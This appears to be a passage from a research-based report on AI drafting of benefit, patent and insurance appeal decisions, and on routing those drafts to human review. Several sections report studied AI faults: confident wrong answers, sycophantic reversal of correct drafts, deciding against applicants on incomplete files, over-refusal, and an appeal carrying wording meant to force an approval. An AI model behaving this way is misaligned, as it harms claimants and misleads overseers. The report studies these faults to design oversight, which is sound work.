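Some of the best evidence that reviewers disagree comes from disability benefits. If the US Social Security Administration (SSA) refuses a claim, the claimant can eventually get a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for the agency but decides independently. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017) compared these judges after adjusting for differences in claimants, hearing offices and other factors. It estimated that a typical claim's chance of success could vary by as much as 46 percentage points between judges.

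Judges still differ widely in how often they allow claims. In the 2023 fiscal year, 1,062 judges each closed more than 200 cases, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025). They allowed 57% of claims on average, but individual rates ranged from 6% to 95%. In one office, one judge allowed 91% of claims and another allowed 21%.

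Staff blamed the differences partly on local healthcare and local industry, but those should affect judges in the same office about equally. The agency also assigns cases in rotation, so the two judges probably received similar claims. If so, they would disagree on at least 70% of those claims, and a model that copied one judge perfectly would match the other at most 30% of the time.

If these two judges heard equal numbers of claims, always predicting "allowed" would be right 56% of the time. A program given only the judge's name could predict "allowed" for one judge and "refused" for the other, and it would be right 85% of the time.

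The Inspector General's report looked at the 12 judges with the highest allowance rates and the 12 with the lowest, and did not conclude that either group was wrong. For most of these judges, the Appeals Council, which is the next stage of review, agreed with over 70% of the decisions it checked, although for at least one judge it checked only two. The Council agrees if substantial evidence supports a decision and the judge made no serious legal error, even if it would have decided differently. Two opposite decisions on the same file could therefore both pass its review, although an accuracy test would count one of them as wrong.

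The range is even wider in asylum cases. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), from a research organisation that analyses government records, found that judges in San Francisco granted between 4.8% and 97.1% of claims, and judges in New York City between 2.6% and 92.4%. An older TRAC report, *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, compares random assignment of cases to a drug trial, because if each judge receives an equivalent mix of people, the strength of their claims cannot explain the gap. The comparison fits the 2025 figures imperfectly because they pool six years in which grant rates fell sharply, and not every judge served for all six. Some judges also hear more cases of people in detention.

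A patent applicant's outcome also depends on who reviews the application, even before any appeal. Lemley and Sampat (2012), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, found that more experienced examiners cited fewer earlier inventions and granted more patents. Schuster's *The Patent Examiner Sweepstakes* (2023) found some evidence that experienced examiners differ less from one another in their decisions on novelty but more in those on obviousness. An appeal to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board could correct for a harsh examiner, and Frakes and Wasserman (2019) studied whether the Board's reversals make examiners more consistent. But Vadera and Gaudry, in *Reversal Rates of Ex Parte Appeals*, reported that the Board's judges also differ in how often they overturn rejections.

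### Fourteen simulated examiners

A patent application normally goes to one examiner, so nobody sees what others would have done with it. Jang, Zidny and colleagues (2026) tried to find out using simulated examiners in *The Patent Lottery*. The team, which overlaps with the one behind *PILOT-Bench*, took 100 appeals from that dataset. This time the model could read the full patent application and the earlier patents in dispute.

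Each simulated examiner is the same language model, Qwen3-235B, with five numbers between 0 and 1 in its instructions. The numbers stand for strictness, how broadly the examiner reads a claim, how much evidence it needs before combining earlier inventions to call a new one obvious, seniority, and technical specialisation. The model works through eight steps, from interpreting the claims to deciding whether to grant the patent, ask for amendments or reject the application.

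The team created seven types of examiner and made two slightly different copies of each. Five types have one extreme trait and are otherwise average. The other two combine several traits. Each of the 14 examiners judged all 100 cases, giving 1,400 decisions. The team also ran 14 neutral examiners for comparison. A "favourable" decision is either a grant or a request for amendments.

| Type of examiner | Main setting | Favourable decisions |
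|---|---|---|
| Lenient advocate | Strictness 0.30, other traits also changed | 99.5% |
| Senior examiner | Seniority 0.85 | 48.0% |
| Easy combiner | Evidence needed to combine inventions 0.25 | 45.5% |
| Broad interpreter | Breadth 0.80 | 43.0% |
| *Neutral* | *All traits about 0.50* | *41.6%* |
| Domain specialist | Specialisation 0.90 | 40.0% |
| Strict gatekeeper | Strictness 0.85 | 8.0% |
| Veteran strict | Strictness 0.80, other traits also changed | 7.0% |

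Raising strictness alone cut favourable decisions from 41.6% to 8.0%, more than five times the effect of any other single trait. The direction of this effect is not evidence about real examiners, because Jang and colleagues wrote it into the instructions. At a strictness of 0.7 or more, they told the model that "rejection serves the public interest" when the evidence is ambiguous. At 0.4 or less, they told it to give the applicant the benefit of the doubt. They acknowledge this and treat only the size of the effect as a finding, but the size also depends on how forcefully they worded the instructions.

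The instructions did not always work as intended. The easy combiner was supposed to find more inventions obvious, and so reject more often than the neutral examiner, but it rejected slightly less often. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The team also found that lenient traits reinforce each other. Adding up the separate effects of the lenient advocate's traits predicts a favourable rate of about 55%, but the actual rate is 99.5%. However, the lenient advocate is the only type with a strictness below 0.4, and so the only one given the sentence about the benefit of the doubt. That sentence alone might explain most of the difference. To find out, the team would need to test an examiner with low strictness and average values for every other trait.

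The simulated examiners disagreed most about obviousness. This is plausible because the law leaves examiners a lot of room to decide whether a specialist would have thought of combining two earlier inventions. In one case, the lenient advocate granted a patent because the earlier inventions did not teach the new feature, and the Board reasoned the same way. A strict examiner called the same feature an obvious extension, as the real examiner had.

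### Changing the model or adding a warning

Jang and colleagues repeated the experiment on 50 of the cases with five more models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. In all six models, the lenient advocate decided favourably most often and the two strict types least often, while the order of the four types in between varied. The consistency at the extremes mostly shows that the models followed the instructions on strictness.

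The actual rates varied much more between models. The lenient advocate granted patents outright in 9% of decisions with the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, and in 57% with DeepSeek-V3. Replacing the model could therefore change who wins, much as replacing an examiner could.

In another run, the team added text telling the examiners that a senior colleague had to approve every grant, that random audits would record missed grounds for rejection as permanent defects, and that wrongly granted patents would count against the examiner. The examiners were also told that wrong rejections could be corrected on appeal. The four moderate types became 13 to 21 percentage points less favourable. The broad interpreter, for example, fell from 53% to 32%. The strict types had little room to fall and dropped by 5 to 7 points, while the lenient advocate dropped by 3.

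This text warned of consequences only for being too generous, so the result does not show that oversight in general makes examiners stricter. A warning about wrongful refusals might have had the opposite effect. The result matters more for anyone writing instructions for a real system, because a paragraph about accountability, with no new law or evidence, changed up to a fifth of the decisions of some types.

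### Did the simulation capture the real decisions?

The 14 examiners covered 99 of the 100 cases, meaning that at least one of them agreed with the Board. The mix of lenient and strict examiners made this almost inevitable. The two lenient advocates decided for the applicant in 199 of their 200 decisions, so they covered nearly every case that the applicant won. The four strict examiners rejected more than 90% of the time and covered nearly every case that the applicant lost. Random decisions made at the same 14 rates would almost certainly cover all 100 cases. Jang and colleagues call coverage alone "weak" evidence.

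A better test is whether the examiners rejected more often when the Board had upheld the rejection. They did so slightly more often, with an average of 61.3% rejecting in upheld cases and 56.6% in overturned ones. Used as a forecast, the decision of one of the 14 examiners picked at random would have a balanced accuracy of about 52%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With only 46 upheld and 37 fully overturned cases, the gap could be due to chance.

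The extreme personalities are probably not the only reason for this. In a pilot on ten appeals, 14 nearly identical neutral examiners rejected in 53 of 70 decisions where the Board had upheld the rejection, and in 58 of 70 where the Board had overturned it. These results give no sign that the model could tell the two groups apart, though ten appeals are too few to prove much.

The neutral examiners also disagreed among themselves in all ten pilot cases, so some of the disagreement between simulated examiners is random variation in the model's answers. Disagreement about an appeal therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the law is unclear or that real examiners would disagree. The main experiment does show a pattern beyond this randomness. In every overturned case, the examiners who rejected were stricter on average than those who granted, but the instructions make that pattern likely.

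The simulated decisions also differ in kind from the real ones. The Board decides whether a rejection was justified for the claims as they stand. An examiner who asks for amendments usually sees something wrong with those claims, so a request for amendments is closer to upholding the rejection than to overturning it. Jang and colleagues still count these requests as favourable, and they account for 61 percentage points of the lenient advocate's 99.5% favourable rate.

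Jang and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their sample deliberately contains more overturned cases than usual, and only one case is from biotechnology. The simulated examiners cannot search for earlier inventions or talk to the applicant. The Board's decision involved eligibility in 29 cases, but the simulated examiners raised it in only one. The only case the examiners as a group failed to cover was a business method the Board had found ineligible. Jang and colleagues say nobody should use the system to grant or reject real applications.

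### Can a model grade the reasoning?

If appeal outcomes are an unreliable standard for judging predictions, researchers could grade the model's reasons instead. Lawyers are expensive, so many researchers use another language model to do the grading.

Jang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol check all 1,400 decisions against five questions, such as whether the examiner used the right legal test and whether later steps contradicted earlier ones. A decision counted as coherent if it passed at least four. Sonnet rated 97.9% of the decisions coherent and Sol 70.1%. They differed most on the legal test, where Sonnet passed 99.6% and Sol only 44.9%. Sol's reason for failing a decision was often that the examiner had called an invention "not new" by combining several earlier ones. That would be a legal mistake, because an invention lacks novelty only if a single earlier source contains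 all of it.

A perfect coherence score would not show that a decision was right. One of the five questions is whether the reasoning fits the examiner's assigned personality, so a strict examiner can earn a point for resolving doubts against the applicant. In the case about the obvious extension, the lenient and strict examiners reached opposite results and both scored five out of five. The team has planned a check by three patent professionals but has not carried it out.

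An experiment in Poland shows that a model's grades can differ widely from experts' grades. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, entered three models in the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides appeals about public contracts. Each model wrote a ruling, which the official examiners and GPT-4o graded out of 100, with a pass mark of 50.

| Model that wrote the ruling | Official examiners | GPT-4o |
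|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 |

The examiners gave all three rulings 0 out of 30 for their use of legal provisions. GPT-4o gave each of them 28, even though it had been given the correct legal analysis. The rulings read well enough that the examiners also thought they were sound at first glance. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably grade more strictly. The sample was also tiny, at one exam case and three rulings.

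Newer graders have done better in some tests. For *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts reviewed 50 cases that a model had graded. The correlation between their scores and the model's ranged from 0.45 for facts to 0.77 for the consistency of the verdict, where 1 would be perfect. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) broke each dispute into separate issues and checked whether an answer had covered each one and reached the right conclusion. On 44 problems, strong models agreed well with Korean lawyers, while weaker ones did not. A grader probably does better with narrow questions like these than when asked to rate the legal analysis out of 30.

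Agreement among graders is weaker evidence. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test on tasks for judges, four models used as graders ranked the competing systems almost identically, with an agreement score of 0.984 out of 1. *Magis-Bench* interprets this as a sign that the rankings reflect real differences in quality. They may, but the four models could also be giving higher scores to the same style of writing.

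In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had three law students and three models rate the thoroughness of GPT-5.4's reasoning about freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models agreed with each other more than the students did, but the correlation between each model's ratings and the students' average was only 0.16 to 0.33. The students gave nearly everything high marks and differed on the exact scores, so no grader could have matched them closely, and the low correlations don't prove that the models were at fault.

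The study also compared the quality of GPT-5.4's reasoning with the accuracy of its predictions. On a five-point scale, the students rated the reasoning an average of 4.27 when the prediction was correct and 4.20 when it was wrong. Accuracy was 77% to 82%, depending on the instructions, while always predicting a violation would have been right 77% of the time. Detailed instructions from a legal expert produced the best reasoning but did not increase the number of correct predictions. With only 22 cases, the study could easily have missed a modest link, but its results don't support using accuracy as a measure of reasoning quality.

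### What a body will do and what it should do

For someone deciding whether to appeal, the best forecast includes the reviewing body's mistakes. If a judge wrongly refuses nearly every claim of a certain kind, a claimant needs to know that. But a system that drafts or makes decisions should not copy that judge's errors.

The Desjardins patent appeal shows that a prediction can match a decision and still be wrong. A model that exactly predicted the Board's March 2025 decision would have received full marks, even though that decision included a mistaken finding on eligibility, which a review panel later overturned.

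Accuracy can even favour the worse system. Suppose that each appeal has one right answer out of two, and that a reviewing body gets it right 85% of the time. A model that copies the body perfectly scores 100% for accuracy but is right in only 85% of appeals. A model that always gives the right answer scores 85%. If a model is right in a share *m* of appeals, the body is right in a share *b*, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree in a share

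*b* × *m* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *m*)

of appeals. A model that is right 90% of the time, and so better than the body, would score only 78%.

Training on past decisions pushes a model towards copying officials' decisions, including their mistakes. If officials have often refused a type of valid claim, the training data labels those refusals as correct, and the model learns to refuse such claims too. A test of the model cannot reveal this problem if the test's answers come from the same officials.

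The best argument for training on past decisions is that a model can learn from many judges at once. One judge's harshness and another's generosity may cancel out, and claimants would no longer depend on which judge they got. If the judges' errors are scattered around the right answer, a model that learned their average could be fairer than most of them. But if most judges err in the same direction, the model will learn that bias and apply it to everyone, including claimants who would have had a judge without it.

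The average can also change over time. In June 2026, US immigration judges denied 94% of asylum claims, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). More than half of claims had succeeded earlier in President Biden's term, but the share granted fell to 32% by the end of that term and, by TRAC's earlier count, to 19% in August 2025, before the Trump administration had hired any new judges. New appointments may explain part of the later decline, since only 43% of the judges who decided asylum cases in fiscal year 2026 had served before President Trump took office in 2025. But among 130 judges who decided cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three-quarters denied a larger share than they had in 2021.

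A model trained on the earlier decisions would have predicted far too many successes in June 2026. A program that printed "denied" for everyone would have been 94% accurate. Someone would have to examine the claims to learn whether either was right about who deserved asylum.

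## Can the system tell which cases need a person?

On present evidence, the system can only partly tell which cases need a person. Several signals identify wrong decisions better than chance, but all of them miss some. The most direct test on appeals covered 11 cases, too few to show how many errors would be missed.

Routing needs a rule for which drafts wait for a person and which take effect at once. The rule can hold a fixed category of appeals, such as all those about urgent surgery, or it can hold every draft that scores below a threshold.

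### What a threshold does

Suppose a model drafts 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. Software gives each draft a score from 0 to 100, and the agency releases the drafts that reach a set threshold.

| Threshold | Drafts released | Wrong drafts released | Error rate among released | Wrong drafts held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| 70 | 800 | 48 | 6% | 52 |
| 90 | 500 | 15 | 3% | 85 |
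| 98 | 200 | 2 | 1% | 98 |

A higher threshold releases fewer errors but gives people more drafts to review. At a threshold of 90, they review 500 drafts, 415 of which were already right. This example assumes a good score. If the score were unrelated to the errors, about 50 of the 500 released drafts would be wrong, and the error rate among released drafts would stay at 10% whatever the threshold.

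Researchers call the share of cases released "coverage". An agency has to report coverage alongside the error rate among released cases, because a system can reach a very low error rate by releasing almost nothing. The error rate also depends on the denominator, since the 15 wrong drafts released at a threshold of 90 are 3% of released drafts but only 1.5% of all appeals.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the theory to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. In its simplest form, a draft should go to a person if

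(chance that the draft is wrong) × (cost of a wrong decision) > (cost of a review).

If a wrong decision costs 20 times as much as a review, the agency should hold for human review any draft with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. An agency that considers wrongful refusals worse than wrongful grants would hold draft refusals at a lower chance of error than draft grants. This version of the rule assumes that the reviewer is always right. *READY or Not* (2026) instead evaluates the whole process, including what happens after a case reaches a person.

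An agency can set the threshold using past cases with known answers. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) calculates a cautious upper estimate of the error rate among released cases for each possible threshold, then picks the threshold that releases the most cases while keeping that estimate within the agency's limit. The guarantee may fail if new appeals differ from the old ones, for example after a change in the law. If the known answers are past officials' decisions, the method counts those decisions as correct. The method also cannot determine whether an agency should release any decision without review.

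### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest score to obtain is the model's own statement of its confidence. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three chatbots 60 disputes in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict and a confidence rating from 1 to 10 on each. Meta AI's average confidence was 9.1, and in 19 of the 60 cases it was wrong with a confidence of at least 9. Perplexity made nine such errors and ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, made four. A rule that released every answer rated 9 or 10 without human review would have released all 32 of these errors.

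The instructions to answer as a senior judge and give a definite verdict may have raised the chatbots' scores. The chatbots got only five to seven right out of ten cases about contract remedies, which a 2018 amendment had changed. An agency could therefore reasonably hold cases that depend on a recent change in the law for human review, however confident the model appears.

Inflated confidence scores can still be useful if wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones. In a pilot by Demir, GPT-6 Luna chose a court ruling in 60% of the questions where none of the listed rulings was right, with an average confidence of 91% in those choices. Yet setting aside every answer with a confidence below 90% reduced the wrong choices about as much as a check by a second, specialised model. An agency would have to test the model on cases with known answers to find such a threshold.

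### Asking more than once

The system could also run the same appeal several times and hold it for a person if the result changes. This would catch many close cases, since the models in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* often contradicted themselves on hard disputes. It would not catch an error that the model repeats every time, as Claude did in all 70 reruns of the spacecraft cases it had got wrong.

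*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) measured how often models consistently give the same wrong answer in a small test on legal documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer in all twelve responses to 25 of 30 questions, but four of those 25 answers were wrong. Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, was consistent on 24 questions and wrong on three of them. Releasing only the consistent answers would have given error rates of 16% for Gemini and 12.5% for Jev.

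Models from different companies might seem likely to make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which had to pick the better of two chatbot responses in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. The paper converts a correlation *ρ* among *n* models into an equivalent number of independent ones:

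*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

By this formula, the three models provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent models.

Suppose an agency uses two models that each get 8% of yes-or-no cases wrong, and releases only the decisions on which they agree. If the models' errors were independent, fewer than 1% of the released decisions would be wrong. If the errors had a correlation of 0.56, about 5% would be wrong.

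The overlap can be even greater for confident errors, which a threshold would let through. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated 96% of a sample of Jev's most confident errors, compared with about 50% expected from the models' usual behavior.

A second model can still help. Demir accepted Gemini 3.8 Flash's choice of ruling only when a decision model, pplx-decider, made the same choice. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%, while unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. When Demir counted a wrong citation as ten times as bad as an unnecessary review, the best rule for most pairs of models sent more than half of the questions to a person.

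The best model for checking another model's drafts may be a weaker one. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading commercial models and those of small open ones. But a weaker model will also disagree with many correct drafts, which a person will then have to read.

### Checking for missing evidence

Some appeals need a person because the file is incomplete, whatever the model's confidence. Gartner's health insurance data has an "insufficient" category for such cases, but a description counts as sufficient if it names the condition and the treatment, even without the patient's history or the terms of the policy.

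That is a low threshold, and only 175 of the 9,745 test cases fell below it. If an agency held those 175 for human review and let ClinicalBERT decide the rest, about a quarter of the model's decisions would still be wrong. Gartner reports only averages across all three categories, not how well the models recognise the insufficient cases.

*Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) tested models on eligibility cases that lacked one to four critical facts, so the right response was to withhold a decision. Almost all the models did this less than 35% of the time. GPT-5.2 did best, at 70% when four facts were missing, but it still decided most of the incomplete cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the applicant ineligible in 94 of 139 incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. When only one fact was missing, it withheld a decision just 7% of the time.

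Asking a model "is anything missing?" is a poor check, because an omission leaves no text for the model to examine. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), models compared AI-written medical notes with transcripts of the consultations and spotted omissions at close to chance. They did better when they checked the facts one at a time. Appeals software could likewise check each case against a list of the facts that each legal requirement depends on. For someone who left a job because of illness, the list might include a doctor's note and the date they told their employer.

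### Challenging the draft

A system can also have a model argue against a draft and hold the case if the draft fails, but sometimes this has no effect. In *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026), a model selecting medical papers reconsidered the 22% it had been unsure about and changed none of its decisions.

At other times, models accept criticism they should reject. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), models fixed 24 of 25 flawed drafts after reading a complaint, but also reversed 41 of 75 drafts that had been fine. When the models recorded their claims before seeing the complaint, wrongful reversals fell from 55% to 12%.

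A different model usually reviews an answer better than the model that wrote it. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers rejected 35% of the correct ones and made 6.6 rejections for each useful correction, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from another model family. If only one model is available, *Cross-Context Review* (2026) suggests giving it the finished draft in a new session, because repeated review in the original conversation was less effective.

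### How Cognitive Core handles an appeal

Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, describes Cognitive Core, a system that combines several of these checks. It divides an appeal into separate steps, each with a fixed form for its output. A typical insurance appeal takes 13 steps of eight kinds:

1. **Retrieve** (four times): collect the patient's record and the relevant rules and guidelines.
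2. **Classify**: assign the case to a medical category.
3. **Investigate** (three times): answer specific questions, such as whether a regulation overrides the insurer's criteria.
4. **Verify**: check each rule separately and record any doubt as a possible violation.
5. **Deliberate**: choose to uphold, overturn, partly overturn or remand, and give the grounds.
6. **Generate**: write the decision.
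7. **Challenge**: make the best case against it.
8. **Govern**: choose the level of human review.

Ordinary program code triggers a challenge after every written decision, so the model cannot skip it. If the decision fails the challenge, a step called reflect examines the objection. This step is meant to separate real flaws from mere pressure, such as a doctor insisting that a case is urgent when the test results suggest otherwise. The system then revises the decision, keeps it or escalates the case.

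Of the four review levels, "auto" and "spot check" let the decision take effect, while "gate" and "hold" suspend the case. People review a 10% sample of the spot-check cases. These checks can reveal a fault that affects many decisions, but they protect few individuals. In the invented example, a threshold of 90 releases 15 wrong drafts, and people reviewing a 10% sample would find one or two of them.

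The govern step chooses a level using the software's own counts, such as the share of sources that returned data and the share of applicable rules that the model checked. It also uses the model's ratings of its own reasoning and warnings about contradictions between steps. A model cannot raise the software's counts by sounding confident. But these counts measure completeness, and a draft that covers every rule can still misapply one.

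The system records each step in a tamper-evident log. It computes a hash, a short code that changes if the text changes, from each new entry and the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ followed by entry *i*)

Altering an old entry breaks the log's hash chain from that point on. Someone who controlled the whole log could recompute all the later hashes, so an agency would need to store copies of the original hashes elsewhere. The log could help officials find the step where an error began, but an intact chain does not show that the recorded reasoning was sound.

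### The test on 11 insurance appeals

Seck compared Cognitive Core with two simpler systems on 11 appeals against insurers' refusals to authorise treatment. ReAct used a single prompt, and Plan-and-Solve used one prompt to write a plan and another to carry it out. Both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and received the same case records and rules as Cognitive Core.

The scores in the paper do not match its own case-by-case results:

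| | Cognitive Core | ReAct | Plan-and-Solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, as stated | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Correct, counted case by case | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Errors, counted case by case | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Errors held for a person | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Cognitive Core's stated accuracy of 91% seems to leave out an appeal that all three systems got wrong. The written list of errors for the two simpler systems omits a different appeal, which the results mark as wrong for both. The scoring notes discuss neither case, so it is better to use the lower counts of correct decisions, which put Cognitive Core's accuracy at 82%.

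The main claim still stands after the recount, because Cognitive Core held both of its errors for review. However, the results show that it released four appeals to spot checks, not the five stated in the text. The fifth was on hold because it contained wording designed to force an approval. A person would therefore have had to review seven of the 11 appeals, including five that the system had decided correctly.

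All four released decisions were right, but the true error rate among released cases could still be as high as about 53% (a one-sided 95% bound). To bring that bound below 5%, Seck would need at least 59 released decisions without an error, which would take about 160 appeals at the same rate of release. The system held both wrong decisions, but this is also weak evidence that it can tell which cases need a person, because a random selection of seven of the 11 appeals would include both errors 38% of the time.

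Seck designed both the system and the cases, and chose cases that would expose the faults the system was built to prevent. Seck accepts that 11 cases are too few for a reliable accuracy figure. The comparison of silent errors also favours Cognitive Core, because the simpler systems could not hold a case. Cognitive Core's default settings use a more capable model for some steps, so the division into steps may not explain all of the difference in accuracy.

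The simpler systems overturned too many refusals. Only three of the 11 should have been overturned in full, but ReAct overturned eight and Plan-and-Solve nine. In one case, the patient had tried only one drug, and not for long enough to meet the insurer's criteria. Both systems found in their analyses that the criteria were unmet but overturned the refusal anyway, even though their instructions said that upholding was correct when the evidence supported it. An agency could check for this fault directly and hold any draft whose result contradicts its findings.

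Agreement between ReAct and Plan-and-Solve would have been a poor sign that a result was correct. The two methods reached the same result in nine appeals, and five of those results were wrong.

The appeal that all three systems got wrong concerned surgery at two levels of the neck, only one of which met the criteria. In the run that Seck describes in detail, Cognitive Core first reached the right answer, a partial overturn. The challenge step rejected it, and the revised decision wrongly approved both levels. That decision also failed its challenge, and the system held the case. The challenge step had helped to cause the error, but it also gave a useful warning about it. Elsewhere the paper lists the same appeal with the right result and fewer steps, so the outcome may have varied between runs.

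### Learning from reviewers' corrections

A score can also come from how often people have corrected similar decisions. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested this approach, which they call evidence-calibrated selection, on 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Whenever a patient's drugs changed, GPT-5-mini had to decide whether a new stage of treatment had begun. Clinicians had already answered these questions for an earlier study, so the team could simulate their reviews.

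The method groups similar changes of treatment and estimates the chance that the model's answer is wrong as

(*e* + 4*π*) ÷ (*n* + 4)

where *n* is the number of similar answers that clinicians have checked, *e* is the number they corrected, and *π* is a starting estimate based on how consistently they decide that kind of change. If *π* is 20% and clinicians have corrected one of 16 similar answers, the estimate is 9%. Clinicians review the patients whose answers have the least support, and their decisions update the estimates and serve as examples for the model.

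The team measured how many patients clinicians had to review before no more than 5% of the whole group still had an error:

| How the method chose patients | Share reviewed |
|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% |
| Clinicians' past corrections | 44.6% |
| The model's stated confidence | 62.2% |
| At random | 81.9% |

Stated confidence did better than random choice, but it hardly distinguished one answer from another, since 96% of the scores were at least 8 out of 10.

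The 5% is a share of all patients, including those clinicians had reviewed. Among the patients nobody had reviewed, about 9% still had at least one wrong answer. The team knew when the error reached 5% only because it already had the right answers. A real user would have to rely on the method's own estimate, which did not fall to 5% until clinicians had reviewed 56% of patients in a typical simulation. That user would have stopped later, with fewer errors left.

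The result may not carry over to appeals. The method relies on counting similar decisions, and 63% of the treatment changes were switches to a different class of drug. Some unemployment disputes may recur often enough for this to work, but an argument about whether an invention is obvious may have few close matches. The method would at least send a new kind of case to a person early, because it would find little support for it. After a change in the law, though, counts of earlier decisions could make a draft look safer than it is.

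Appeal reviewers also disagree more than the method allows for. If a disability claimant's chance of success can differ by 46 percentage points between judges, a correction may reflect who reviewed the draft rather than a mistake in it.

The clinicians had made their decisions before GPT-5-mini produced its answers, but a referee in Nevada would see the model's draft before deciding. If referees approve wrong drafts, the software will count those drafts as correct and send fewer like them for review. An agency could limit this by having some referees decide a random sample of appeals without seeing the drafts, and using only those decisions to update the score.

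## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Human reviewers catch some errors, but in experiments people often accept a wrong recommendation on a question they would have answered correctly on their own. Most of the evidence comes from benefits caseworkers, law students, teachers and doctors. No one yet knows how many wrong draft rulings a referee in an unemployment appeal would catch.

### What the catch rate does to the final error rate

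A reviewer can approve a wrong draft or spoil a right one. If a share *e* of the drafts are wrong, reviewers correct a share *c* of those, and they wrongly change a share *w* of the right ones, then the share of final decisions that are wrong is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

In 10,000 appeals, if *e* is 10%, *c* is 60% and *w* is 2%, the model gets 1,000 drafts wrong and reviewers miss 400 of them. Reviewers also wrongly change 180 of the 9,000 correct drafts, so 580 final decisions are wrong. The table shows the totals at other catch rates.

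| Catch rate (*c*) | Wrong drafts approved | Right drafts spoiled | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 180 | 280 |
| 60% | 400 | 180 | 580 |
| 30% | 700 | 180 | 880 |
| 18% | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |
| 0% | 1,000 | 180 | 1,180 |

If reviewers catch 18% of the errors, the agency ends up with as many wrong decisions as it would without review. Below that rate, review increases the number of wrong decisions.

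A more accurate model makes it harder for human review to reduce errors. If only 2% of the drafts were wrong and the reviewers behaved as before, they would correct 120 errors and introduce 196 new ones. In practice, the share of correct drafts that reviewers make wrong (*w*) would probably fall as they came to trust the drafts, but the share of wrong drafts they correct (*c*) might fall too. A reviewer who signs everything has a *c* and a *w* of zero, and one who distrusts the tool may raise both. When 10% of drafts are wrong, a one-point rise in *w* cancels a nine-point rise in *c*, so reviewers have to get better at telling wrong drafts from right ones, not just more suspicious.

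### When the recommendation is wrong

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits, who help people apply for SNAP, the US food benefit programme, but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers chose the suggestions in advance and varied the share that were correct from 53% to 100% across participants.

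The suggestions raised average accuracy from 49% to 70%. On the 35 questions that some participants saw with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers got 38% right with no suggestion, 73% with a correct one and 18.5% with a wrong one. On easy questions, which about three-quarters of the control group answered correctly, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by roughly two-thirds, although there were only four such questions.

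In the formula, the caseworkers had a *c* of about 18% and a *w* of about 27% on these questions. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, they would give a wrong answer about 33% of the time, more than three times as often as the chatbot alone. They would still do much better than the control group, which got 62% wrong.

A referee should do better than these caseworkers, because the questions were deliberately hard, the researchers asked participants not to look anything up, and 37% of them failed an attention check. But it is worrying for any kind of review that the caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They agreed with accurate and inaccurate chatbots about equally often.

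Whether reviewers catch an error can also depend on its direction. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI system. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8 and others saw work that deserved a 2, so the suggested grade was always wrong. Each teacher then gave their own grade.

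When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair grade. After statistical adjustment, that gap was 0.3 points, or 22%, wider when the grade was labelled as coming from an AI. When the grade was too generous, the label made no clear difference. The task was easier than any appeal, because the five answers were already marked correct or incorrect and teachers only had to count them. If referees behave the same way, the errors they are most likely to leave uncorrected are unjustified refusals, and recent tests found that some models refuse too readily.

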